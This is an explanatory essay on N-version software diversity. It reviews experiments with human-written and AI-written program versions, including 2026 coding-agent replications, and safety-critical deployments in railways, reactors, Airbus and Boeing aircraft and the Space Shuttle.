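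The NASA trend may depend less on reliability than on which faults were active. According to Walker and Caglayan's counts, two of the 20 programs caused about 98 per cent of the failures, and nearly all of these must have occurred in the two least reliable states. Only 18 of the 1,140 possible three-version systems contain both programs, so voting removed most of those failures. The five programs that mishandled the comparisons between faces did so in the state with a ratio of 3.4, where many three-version systems had two members that made this error.

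The Online Judge results support Hatton in one respect, since the average gain from pairing was larger for reliable programs than for unreliable ones. But they concern short programs and 1-out-of-2 systems. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the ratio can move in either direction and that nobody can predict which on a given project. Hatton's argument therefore does not hold as a general rule, though he may well be right in particular cases. None of these experiments gave one team the budget of three and compared the results, which would be needed to settle the matter.

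### Insurance against a bad version

So far the comparisons have all used average failure rates. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, argue that the average is often the wrong measure. The buyer of a safety-critical system usually wants it never to fail in its working life. Suppose that a project might produce any of several systems, that system i has probability pᵢ of being the one produced, and that its pfd is qᵢ. The probability of at least one failure in T demands is then

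1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ.

An invented example shows how this differs from the average. Nine projects in ten deliver a program that never fails, and the tenth delivers one with a pfd of 0.001, so the average pfd is 0.0001. The bad program is almost certain to fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so the buyer of a single program has about a 10 per cent risk of a failure over those demands, because that is the chance of getting the bad program. If every program had the average pfd, the risk would be 63 per cent.

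A 1-out-of-2 system reduces that chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent if the teams work separately, because both then deliver a bad program in only one project in a hundred. This holds even if two bad programs always fail on the same demands. On this view, a second version mainly protects against an unusually bad first one, and it can be worth having even though it adds nothing when both are bad.

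The experiments fit this picture, because in most of them a few bad programs caused most of the failures. The worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs accounted for just over half of all the failures, and the worst of the 34 Hong Kong programs for 58 per cent. All of these programs had passed an acceptance test, so their developers had no obvious reason to single out the worst ones.

Majority voting gives weaker insurance, since it needs two good programs out of three. If a version is free of faults with probability p, Bishop calculates that at least two of three are free of faults with probability

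p²(3 − 2p).

If the chance p that a single version is fault-free is 0.5, the chance that most of the three versions are fault-free is also 0.5, so three versions are no better than one. When p is 0.9, the chance of lacking a fault-free majority is 2.8 per cent, compared with a 10 per cent chance that a single version is faulty. When p is 0.99, the figures are 0.03 per cent and 1 per cent. Voting is thus most valuable to developers who already write good software. The calculation is pessimistic because it counts any two faulty versions as a lost vote, but it also uses the same p for a single version, although one team with the whole budget might do better than each of the three.

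### From experiments to large systems

Popov and colleagues show why it is risky to use these experiments to predict how much a second version will help. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average pair made up of one program from each university failed about 30 times as often as independence predicts, and about 1/64 as often as the average single program. Either ratio could be assumed to hold for other projects, but the two assumptions lead to different predictions. If both teams' programs were 100 times as reliable, the first ratio would give a pfd of one in a billion for the pair, and the second would give one in ten million. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that favours either.

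They do accept one generalisation, that a 1-out-of-N system is more reliable on average than one version, but this follows from mathematics. Experiments are needed to measure the size of the gain, which depended heavily on the task, the specification and a few bad programs. When the programs were reliable, the gain was usually well below what independent failures would give, with the Hong Kong total as the main exception.

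The programs were also small. The largest in Hong Kong had about 4,500 lines and the naval system had 8,000, so they provide little evidence about faults in the connections between components. Nobody has paid for dozens of versions of a large program to count such faults.

Commercial packages that do the same job offer a partial substitute. Van der Meulen describes a four-year study by Les Hatton and Andy Roberts of nine packages for processing seismic data, all written independently in Fortran. Given the same data and settings, the packages could produce results that differed in the first or second decimal place, which made the results practically useless. Hatton and Roberts attributed the differences entirely to software errors and found that they were not random. The packages were unreliable even though professionals had developed them. Without known correct results, comparing the packages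 could reveal that something was wrong but not which package was right.

Ilir Gashi tested whether the faults reported for each of four database servers, including products from Oracle and Microsoft, also occurred in the others. Very few of the faults affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. This is encouraging evidence about large, professionally built software. But bug reports include only the faults that users noticed and reported, and they do not show how often each fault causes a failure in use. Two products could share very few faults and still fail together often, if the shared faults affect frequent demands.

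## Experiments with programs written by AI

Cost was always the main practical objection to N-version programming, but AI models can now write an extra version of a program for very little money. In 2026 three groups of researchers measured how often such versions fail together. One group, Ron and colleagues, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents' average program failed less often than the students' had, but a vote among three programs brought a much smaller gain than it had with the students' programs.

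### The 1986 experiment repeated

A coding agent is a language model with tools for writing files, running programs and correcting its own code. Ron and colleagues used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) in 23 combinations of agent and model. Each combination made one attempt at the launch interceptor program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69. Like the students, the agents received the original specification, 15 sample cases and the function for comparing numbers to limited precision. The instructions did not suggest an algorithm.

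To enter the main test, a program had to handle 200 random cases correctly, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced one that did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave wrong outputs. All six of Cursor's programs passed, but only 8 of Gemini's 15. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair a program that failed at this stage.

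The 48 versions then ran on the same million random cases. A new reference program in Python, which had passed 82 tests of its own, served as the oracle. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. In the 1986 experiment, six of 27 versions never failed, according to Knight and Leveson's table, although Ron and colleagues put the number at three.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if versions failed independently. This was an excess of 29 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. The excess was much larger within each language.

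| Language | Versions | Cases with two or more failures | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 429 | 115 |
| Python | 18 | 419 | 24 |
| Rust | 17 | 419 | 4.9 |
| Pascal | 13 | 419 | 2.7 |

### One mistake in 18 programs

The number 419 appears three times because the same mistake occurs in all three languages. Ron and colleagues do not list the failures of each version, but their totals are detailed enough to work them out. The next table, derived from those totals, reproduces their average failure count, the observed and expected counts for each language, and the 121 pairs of versions that failed on exactly the same cases.

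| Versions | Failures of each version (derived) |
|---|---|
| 27 | None |
| 16 | The same 419 cases |
| 1 | Those 419 and 550 others |
| 1 | Those 419 and 10,050 others |
| 2 | The same 10 cases |
| 1 | 435 cases that no other version failed on |

Eighteen of the 48 versions (eight in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python) failed on the same 419 cases. In the 1986 experiment, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on the same case.

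The mistake affects two of the 15 launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles can differ greatly when the points are nearly in a line. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this mistake calculates that they do not.

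Such a basic mistake probably caused so few failures because of the error masking that Bishop described in this task. When one group of points really does not fit, it hides a wrong answer about another group. A fault that shows up on 419 cases in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing an acceptance test of 200 cases.

Another fault concerned angles. The oracle checks whether the interior angle at a point is less than π − ε, for a small allowance ε. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead checked whether the outer angle (2π minus the interior angle) is greater than π + ε. The two checks are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function treats two numbers as equal if their difference is small relative to their size, so the checks can disagree close to the limit. Ron and colleagues attribute this fault to the specification, which leaves the choice of angle open.

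They also trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their evidence does not support this. The requirement about the circle is clear, and the programs used the wrong geometry. The Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, so all 419 coincident failures they share with the other languages come from the circle mistake. At most ten of the 429 coincident failures can come from the ambiguous angle. Even that ambiguity is partly a matter of judgement, since Knight and Leveson blamed a very similar fault, comparing cosines instead of angles, on the programmers' poor grasp of numerical analysis.

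### How much the vote helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and counted how often a majority of each group failed. The average fell from 387 failures per million for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

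The worst version failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-version average. Without it, the average single version fails 173 times and the average group of three fails 123 times. The table compares these figures with those from 1986. The two 2026 averages that exclude the worst version are calculated from the breakdown above.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
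|---|---|---|
| Failures per million, one version | 698 | 387 |
| Failures per million, 2-out-of-3 | 37 | 131 |
| Ratio | 19 | 3.0 |
| One version, without the worst | 354 | 173 |
| 2-out-of-3, without the worst | 32 | 123 |
| Ratio | 11 | 1.4 |

The average single program was more reliable in 2026 than in 1986, but the average voting system was more than three times as reliable in 1986 as in 2026. The students in 1986 made more mistakes, but their mistakes differed enough that voting removed most of them.

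A short calculation shows why the vote did so little for the agents' programs. A version chosen at random has the circle fault with probability 18/48, or 38 per cent. A group of three is outvoted if two or three of its members have the fault. The number of such groups is

C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406,

which is 31 per cent of the 17,296. Someone who replaces one random version with three therefore lowers the chance of having a system with this fault only from 38 to 31 per cent. Five versions would lower it to 27 per cent. Another 46 groups contain both of the versions that share ten failures. Subtracting these as well leaves 11,844 groups that never fail, exactly the number that Ron and colleagues report, and the average comes out at 130.99, which also matches theirs.

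In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these 419 cases have a difficulty of 0.375, and voting works badly on them because that is close to one half. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 0.3 times per million on average, so the actual rate is more than 400 times as high. A 1-out-of-2 system would have averaged 57 failures per million, fewer than the vote.

The vote did protect well against the worst version. No group of three failed more than 419 times, because no other version shared the worst one's remaining 10,050 failures. This is the insurance that Popov and colleagues describe. A longer acceptance test would have given the same protection, although it would have needed an oracle, which a vote does not. The worst version had only a 12 per cent chance of passing 200 cases and would almost certainly have failed a test of 1,000.

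Choosing a better agent would also have helped more than voting. All 11 admitted programs by OpenAI Codex ran without a failure, so any one of them was better than the average group of three. Nobody could have known this before the test, and a different task might favour a different agent.

Ron and colleagues ran each combination only once, on one task, and they say a repeat would probably change the exact counts. Knight and Leveson published the specification with their 1986 paper, so the models may have seen solutions to it during training. This would tend to make the models' programs more reliable but more alike.

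### Different models, languages and prompts

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming contest problems, since one task cannot show which kinds of variety help in general. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three prompts. One simply asked for a program, another also asked the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. They generated five programs per problem with each combination of model, language and prompt, then discarded the roughly 41 per cent that failed three basic tests.

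To measure overlap, they compared the tests that each pair of programs failed. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures under independence is F₁F₂/T. The score is the actual number minus the expected number, in standard deviations. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected number is 0.9. If they fail the same three, the score is 3.

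The average score was 2.04, and about 66 per cent of pairs overlapped significantly more than they would if failures were independent. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the score cannot exceed 3, so 2.04 indicates a very strong overlap. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. Part of that rise occurred because the maximum score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests.

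Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. The share of systems that passed every test rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Unless averaging by problem makes a large difference, the figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with their other counts, in which only 68 per cent of the retained programs were fully correct. They also calculated that voting achieved 0.43 of the gain expected from independent failures with three programs, and 0.44 with five. The next table shows how the fraction for three programs depended on what the programs had in common.

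| What varies | Fraction of the independent gain, all three the same | Fraction, at least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, using different languages helped somewhat, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution, the programs did not fail in unusual places. Running one model repeatedly, the easiest way to get many versions, helped least. For five programs by the same model, the fraction was only 0.24.

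The choice of models also mattered greatly. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain in votes among three and 0.69 in votes among five. Voting made one pair of weak models less reliable. No combination was better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97. Weaker models with a majority of the votes can overrule the strongest one when it is right.

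The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on where the values were. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. But voting depends more on which inputs make the programs fail than on why they fail. If the same mistake makes three programs fail on different inputs, as the cosine mistake of 1986 usually did, the other two can outvote whichever one fails.

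None of the 12 models was among the most capable of 2026. Stronger models wrote programs whose failures overlapped less with those of other models' programs, apparently because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models shared. Programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

### Pairing programs by AI with programs by people

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI-written programs with thousands of old submissions to the Online Judge, the contest site that van der Meulen had used. They had 14 models write C, C++, Java and Pascal programs for three of the site's problems. For some models they also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They measured the ratio of a single program's failure rate to that of a 1-out-of-2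 pair.

The gains for AI pairs were usually smaller than independent failures would give. They were often larger than the gains for human pairs, but not on every problem. Some of the ratios are very large, but a large ratio can occur even when failures aren't independent. On the 3n+1 problem, in pools with an average failure probability of one in ten million, AI pairs failed 11,500 times less often than single programs, and human pairs 1,900 times less often. A faulty program fails on at least one of the 5,000 test cases, so at most about one program in 2,000 in such a pool can be faulty. The second program in a pair will therefore nearly always pass every test, and the ratio would be about 2,000 even if all the faulty programs failed on the same case.

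Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one usually improved reliability the most. On the Factovisors problem, in pools with an average failure probability of one in 100,000, mixed pairs failed 407 times less often than single programs, compared with 212 times for pairs of human programs and 119 times for pairs of AI programs. On the 3n+1 problem, some mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative correlation was possible.

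The test data suggest that the negative correlation came from the order of the inputs. The 3n+1 program receives two numbers and must examine every number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 cases, the human programs failed about 43 per cent of the time and programs by commercial models only about 2.5 per cent. The first number ranged from 1 to 100 and the second from 1 to 50, so the first is larger in exactly 3,725 cases. Many of the human programmers had almost certainly assumed that the smaller number always comes first. The commercial models mostly avoided this mistake, perhaps because solutions to the problem have been online for many years. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen such material. The models would not have this advantage on a new specification, so the gain from mixed pairs may be smaller there.

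Raising the temperature made the AI programs differ more from one another but left fewer usable ones. On Factovisors, an increase from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the number of usable programs from 3,723 to 1,964. The increase had no effect on the gain from pairing an AI program with a human one.

Almeida and colleagues also found large gains from combining languages. On 3n+1, at an average failure probability of one in 20,000, pairing C++ with Java improved reliability by a factor of 44,378, compared with about 4,790 for AI pairs drawn without regard to language. This seems to conflict with the other two studies, in which language mattered moderately or not at all. The kinds of fault involved may explain the difference. Contest programs often fail because they run too slowly or use too much memory, which depends partly on the language. The circle mistake is a misunderstanding of geometry, so an agent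 that makes it in Pascal can also make it in Rust. The study covered only three problems and its ratios are extreme, so it is weak evidence that combining languages will help in other software.

### Proving versions equivalent and choosing between them

Two other projects use AI-written versions without a majority vote. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that takes an existing C function and asks a language model for alternative versions in C or Go. It tests each version and then uses a formal checker to try to prove that the version always gives the same result as the original. The finished program runs several versions and stops if their outputs differ.

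The tool requested 600 versions of 30 functions from widely used open-source software. Of these, 455 passed the projects' own tests, but the checker proved only 170 equivalent. It could not handle some of the others, and for some it found inputs on which the two versions disagreed, so passing a project's tests did not guarantee correctness.

This method protects against faults in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. In trials with three known bugs in the Clang compiler, the compiler mistranslated the original function but not the alternatives, and the program stopped instead of giving a wrong answer. The method does not protect against a mistake in the original function, because the proof ensures that every version has the same mistake.

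Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, asked how to choose among programs written by different models. The best of ten models repaired 112 of 525 bugs in Java software. Between them, the ten models repaired 205, 83 per cent more, so their abilities complemented one another. To benefit from this, a developer must be able to recognise the right repair.

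Agreement between candidate repairs was a poor guide to which ones worked. Each model proposed ten repairs per bug, and Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues selected ten of the 100 candidates. When they chose those whose code most resembled the rest, the selection contained a working repair for at most 25 bugs. Choosing candidates that differed from one another raised this to as many as 167. They call the first result a popularity trap, because the models often proposed similar wrong repairs. However, they compared the text of the code rather than its outputs, so the result does not show how well voting on outputs would have worked. The figure of 167 also counts a success if any of the ten selected candidates passes the tests, so the method needs a good acceptance test, as a recovery block does.

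### Does the specification become the weak point?

If versions cost almost nothing, a team can have as many as it likes, but they will usually all come from one specification. The specification was the main source of the faults that remained in the Karlsruhe and PODS reactor programs. Almeida and colleagues may have found a modern example. On their third problem, Factors and Factorials, the commercial models did badly on 98 of the 99 test cases and the open models on all 99, although most of the human programs were correct. More AI versions would not have solved this problem. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models misunderstood the required output format.

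Extra versions can also reveal gaps in a specification. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes a drawing application that one developer built in five versions with AI help: four native programs in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and one that runs in a browser. All five read the same 23,000-line specification when they start and build their screens from it. Hickey compared the versions by hand and treated any difference as a sign of a bug or a gap in the specification.

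One gap in the specification was whether a program should keep a colour's hue when the user reduces its saturation to zero, which turns it grey. Two programs lost the hue, so a green came back as red when the user raised the saturation again. The other two kept it. The specification had allowed both behaviours, and Hickey changed it to require programs to keep the hue.

A majority vote would sometimes have chosen the wrong behaviour. In a similar case with printing colours, three of the four native programs lost the user's colour when black reached 100 per cent, and Hickey decided that the fourth, which kept it, was right. Comparing the programs was useful because it led a person to check the specification, which an automatic vote would not have done.

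Hickey found that a second program revealed most gaps in the specification, and recommends three or four programs. When the specification allowed several readings, the AI model usually chose one without mentioning the others. A gap therefore stays hidden if every version follows the same reading, which is more likely if the same model writes them all. In this project the programs also shared much of their design, and the developer carried changes from one to the next. The report covers one developer's experience and has no comparison group.

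The evidence does not show that the specification is now the main weak point. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, nearly all the coincident failures came from a mathematical mistake that a better specification might not have prevented. Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with precise requirements and a single correct behaviour, and the programs still failed together. What the models have learned is a separate shared cause of failure. Shape of Code notes that people often blame the common specification for common mistakes, but adds that no known published study has tested this.

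Such a study would need several independently written specifications of the same task. Knight and Leveson describe an early attempt by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who had two specifications written separately in a formal language and checked them against each other before programming began. Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all three, so any misunderstanding that person had of the task could have appeared in all of them.

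Using AI to write the versions makes it practical to measure how difficult each demand is before choosing a design. A team could have AI models write a hundred programs, run them on realistic demands and see which demands many of them get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's theory requires this information. The team would still need to know the right answers, though, and finding them has not become as easy as writing the programs. Hickey spent more of the remaining time on manual testing than on anything else.

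## Diverse software in service: aircraft, railways, reactors and computers

When two programs disagree in a railway or aircraft system, the system has to respond, whereas an experimenter can record the disagreement and move on to the next test case. How the system can respond depends on whether it has a safe state, a condition it can enter at any moment and stay in without danger. Trains and reactors have one, but an aircraft in flight does not, so its designers must find a way for it to keep operating after a disagreement.

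### Railways, wing flaps and reactors

Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points, signals and traffic around Gothenburg. Knight and Leveson describe how the signals turned red whenever the programs' results differed. Two programs are enough because the signals can turn red before anyone knows which program is right. A software fault can cause a wrong green signal only if both programs give the same wrong result.

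Airbus applied the same principle to one part of an aircraft. On the A310, two programs running on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. The system compares the programs' outputs continuously and disconnects after a preset delay if they differ by more than a set threshold. The crew can then follow backup procedures to fly on and land, so the slats and flaps have a safe state even though the aircraft as a whole does not.

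Canada's CANDU reactors have two differently designed computer systems, each of which triggers its own shutdown mechanism, according to Bishop. Neither system compares its output with the other's. The drawback of such a 1-out-of-2 system is that either computer can stop the reactor needlessly. If each did so once in ten years, the plant would have about two unnecessary shutdowns in that time. These shutdowns are safe but cost money, as do red signals on a railway.

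### Airbus flight controls and the Space Shuttle

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes its two types of flight control computer, which use different microprocessors. One type controls the elevators and ailerons, and the other controls the spoilers and elevators. Each computer has a control channel, which commands the surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks the commands. Each channel of each type has its own software, so there are four different programs.

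If the two channels of a computer differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set period, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The aircraft can fly with only one computer working. If none works, the pilots still have a mechanical connection to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, which controls pitch.

Airbus developed all four programs to the strictest civil aviation software standard of the time. It treated the differences between them as an extra precaution, and the aircraft's certification did not depend on those differences.

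By December 1992 the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. In one case both elevator-and-aileron computers failed because the air conditioning had broken down and their batch contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. The spoiler-and-elevator computers took over, as the designers had intended. Diversity worked here, but through differences in hardware rather than software.

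The Space Shuttle had four computers running identical primary software, written by IBM, and a fifth running a backup written separately by Rockwell. The commander or pilot could switch to the backup by pressing a button on the control stick, as the astronaut Mike Mullane recalls in Amazing Stories. This arrangement needs no voter to choose between the two programs, but the crew must recognise in time that the primary software has gone wrong.

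NASA had at first planned to fly without backup flight control software. A review panel called this an unnecessary risk, partly because the scheme for synchronising the main computers was so complex. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch of the first orbital flight, astronauts and technicians could not start the backup software because of a synchronisation problem. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, explains that the backup could not have started properly while the primary software was already running in the other four computers.

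The Shuttle took off two days later. According to a later account, Garman's *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, engineers fully understood the fault only after the launch. The fault was in the timing between the main and backup computers, so it would not have delayed a Shuttle with no backup software.

### When correct versions disagree

Two correct programs can disagree because different methods of calculation round numbers differently. If a program then compares the result with a limit, a tiny difference can change what it does next. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989) that there is no way to guarantee that versions which compare such numbers will all reach the same decision.

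Suppose a controller averages the readings of three temperature sensors. It opens a cooling valve to 70 per cent if the average is at least 100 degrees, and to 40 per cent otherwise. Two versions calculate with four significant figures, and all three sensors read 100.0.

| | Version that adds first | Version that divides first |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 100.0 + 100.0 + 100.0 = 300.0 | 100.0 ÷ 3 = 33.33 |
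| Second step | 300.0 ÷ 3 = 100.0 | 33.33 + 33.33 + 33.33 = 99.99 |
| At least 100? | Yes | No |
| Valve opening | 70 per cent | 40 per cent |

The averages differ by 0.01 degrees, a tenth of the smallest step the sensors can show. Either is accurate enough, and either valve setting would probably be acceptable at this temperature. But the settings are so far apart that even a voter that allows for rounding would report a disagreement.

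Making the comparison less strict only moves the problem to a different value. If both versions treat anything within 0.05 degrees of the limit as having reached it, they agree on this case, but the effective limit becomes 99.95. Averages of 99.95 and 99.94 would then lead to different valve settings. Calculating with more digits makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The coding agents' programs that disagreed with their oracle about an angle near its limit had the same problem.

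With three versions and a single yes-or-no decision, at least two versions will always agree. Two such decisions in a row create four possible paths through the program, so three correct versions can produce three different outputs and leave the voter without a majority. If the versions store their decisions, they may keep disagreeing long after the temperature has moved away from the limit.

The usual remedy is a cross-check point. Before the decision is made, a vote on the versions' averages selects one value, and all the versions continue with it. Bishop notes that such points restrict the software's design and could make the versions less diverse. Every version must calculate the same quantity at the same stage, which excludes any method that never calculates it. The six-language experiment at UCLA had this weakness. Bishop considers it unclear how much diversity is lost in practice,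 since most faults in experiments came from particular modules and from gaps in the programmers' knowledge or the specification.

Many safety systems can avoid the problem. Railway interlocking, which prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes, works with values such as "on" and "off" that need no rounding. A reactor protection system compares measurements with limits, but in a borderline case it can safely either shut down or wait, so slight differences between its versions only cause a short delay until conditions change. In continuous control, such as steering, each version keeps receiving new measurements of the system's behavior, which tends to make their outputs converge again.

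Two correct railway signalling programs can still disagree. If two trains approach a single track from opposite ends, one program may hold the eastbound train and the other the westbound. Under the Swedish rule this would turn both signals red, which is safe but leaves both trains waiting. A system that has to keep traffic moving must choose one program's complete set of signals, because a separate vote on each signal could combine parts of different plans.

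### What tolerances and delays cost

Programs that run on separate computers often read their inputs at slightly different moments, so their outputs differ whenever the inputs are changing. The A310 and A320 designs allow for this with a threshold and a time delay. Both reduce false alarms but also let some real errors pass.

Suppose a control surface can move at 30 degrees per second and two channels read its position 0.05 seconds apart. Their readings can differ by 1.5 degrees when everything is working, so the threshold must be higher than that. A faulty channel could then be wrong by 1.5 degrees indefinitely without anyone noticing. If the system also waits 0.2 seconds before it disconnects, a fault that drives the surface at full speed moves it 6 degrees in that time. Shortening the delay or lowering the threshold would make the system disconnect more often when nothing is wrong.

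False alarms can be dangerous too. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 shut down almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei with 87 people on board. According to the Taiwanese investigators' findings, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, the command and monitoring channels in these computers do not run exactly in step, and at that moment they were unusually far apart. The pilot was pressing the rudder pedals as the aircraft switched from its in-flight steering rules to its ground rules. The first computer shut down because its two channels' rudder orders differed by more than the threshold. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their channels were also far out of step, and they shut down as well.

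The crew lost the ground spoilers, the thrust reversers and the automatic brakes. They braked manually and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet from the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that this software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without another known case.

The channels disagreed because of timing, and the comparison then removed computers that could otherwise have kept working. Having three computers did not help, because all three used the same comparison and had the same timing problem. Bishop's point about continuous control has little application here, because feedback needs time to bring the channels together and the aircraft was changing from one set of rules to another. In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, Daniels (2021) classifies the incident as a well-known computer science problem in which parts of a system receive conflicting information.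 Boeing designed the 777's flight controls to avoid failures of that type.

### Boeing's choice and errors in the requirements

Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, keeping the versions independent would have required restricting communication between its software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements for what the software should do, and every version would share those errors.

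Ashmore and colleagues give a somewhat different account. They write that different teams developed the 777's software, all in the programming language Ada, but that most of the diversity came from the hardware. The aircraft has three identical primary flight computers, each containing three different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. Each processor needs its own Ada compiler. They also report that on an earlier Boeing project, the 7J7, separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they could not remain independent. Both accounts suggest that Boeing found it hard to keep teams apart and still make sure they understood the task.

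Boeing's argument is strongest where most serious errors are in the requirements. The Karlsruhe and PODS experiments support it, since the specifications caused most of the faults that remained in those reactor programs. The argument is weaker for mistakes made despite a clear requirement, such as the coding agents' mistake about circles. Boeing published no comparison of the errors that contact between engineers prevented with those a separately written program would have caught.

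An accident on an Airbus A330 shows how an error can get past both reviews and comparison. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down. The movement threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011) attributes the accident to a rare hardware failure combined with a weakness in the flight control software.

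The software used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Three units each supplied a value. Normally the computers averaged the first two values after checking them against the third. If the first or second value suddenly differed from the others, the software ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. It then treated the next readings as valid. On this flight, one unit produced a second false spike just as the 1.2 seconds ended.

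The ATSB used simulations to reconstruct what happened next. The software averaged the false value of 50.6 degrees with a correct value of 2.3 degrees and obtained about 26 degrees. The aircraft would have been close to a stall at that angle, so the computer lowered the nose. Two protective functions acted together and moved the elevators by 10 degrees. The pilots' control sticks had no effect on the pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

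The comparison between the command and monitoring channels detected a difference only because the channels had sampled the data at different times, and so reached the same false angle at slightly different moments. If they had been perfectly synchronised, their wrong commands would probably have matched. The first computer lost control of the elevators about two seconds after the dive began. By then the command, which lasted less than two seconds, had caused most of the damage.

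Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations and tests did not reveal the weakness. A second program that filtered the data by the same rule would have had the same weakness. Functional diversity might have helped more. It means meeting one safety need with channels that use different measurements or physical principles, such as two instruments that estimate airspeed in different ways. Bishop recommends functional diversity where possible because it offers some protection against errors in the requirements. He considers separately written software a reasonable choice where functional diversity is impractical and the requirements are well established, as in railway interlocking.

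### Identical copies and competing products

In Tandem's commercial computers, a second, identical copy of the software survived 82 per cent of software-caused failures, mostly because its machine was in a slightly different state from the first. Copies in the same state don't have this protection. NATS, the British air traffic control company, kept a second flight server ready to take over from the first. Ashmore and colleagues describe how an action triggered a hidden fault in the first server and made it shut down. The second server ran identical software and shut down too, which disrupted up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

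Restarting a program can also clear a temporary problem. Ashmore and colleagues mention a military aircraft in which all the computers failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to coast through the interruption, and the pilot did not notice. Engineers discovered the fault only because an unrelated weapons test had recorded a lot of data. A restart would have helped less if the condition that caused the failure had lasted longer.

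Companies can also buy existing products instead of commissioning new versions. The database servers that Gashi compared shared very few reported faults, and C compilers seem to be even more diverse. Researchers spent nearly three years compiling randomly generated C programs with several compilers and comparing the compiled programs' behavior. They reported about 300 bugs, but never saw two independent compilers give the same wrong result on one test. This is encouraging for designs such as the 777's, which use several compilers to reduce the risk of shared faults.

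The compilers may share so few failures because most of their bugs were deep inside the optimiser, the part of a compiler that rewrites code to make it run faster. Each compiler represents code differently at that stage, so programmers working on different compilers face different problems. The launch interceptor programs all had to solve the same geometry problems, which gave their programmers more opportunities to make the same mistakes. Diversity may therefore work better against faults that come from a product's internal design than against faults that come from the task.

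The compiler evidence has gaps. If every compiler gave the same wrong result, comparing them would not reveal the error. The tests also left out some difficult and rarely used parts of the language, such as the rules for rounding floating-point numbers, where shared mistakes are more likely. Compilers with different names may also share code. Many C++ compilers, for example, use the same front end, the part that reads and interprets the source code.

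### How much the service record can tell

Companies rarely publish reliability data for safety-critical systems. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that they knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse software. They thought it reasonable to believe that diversity had contributed to this record, but could not tell how much.

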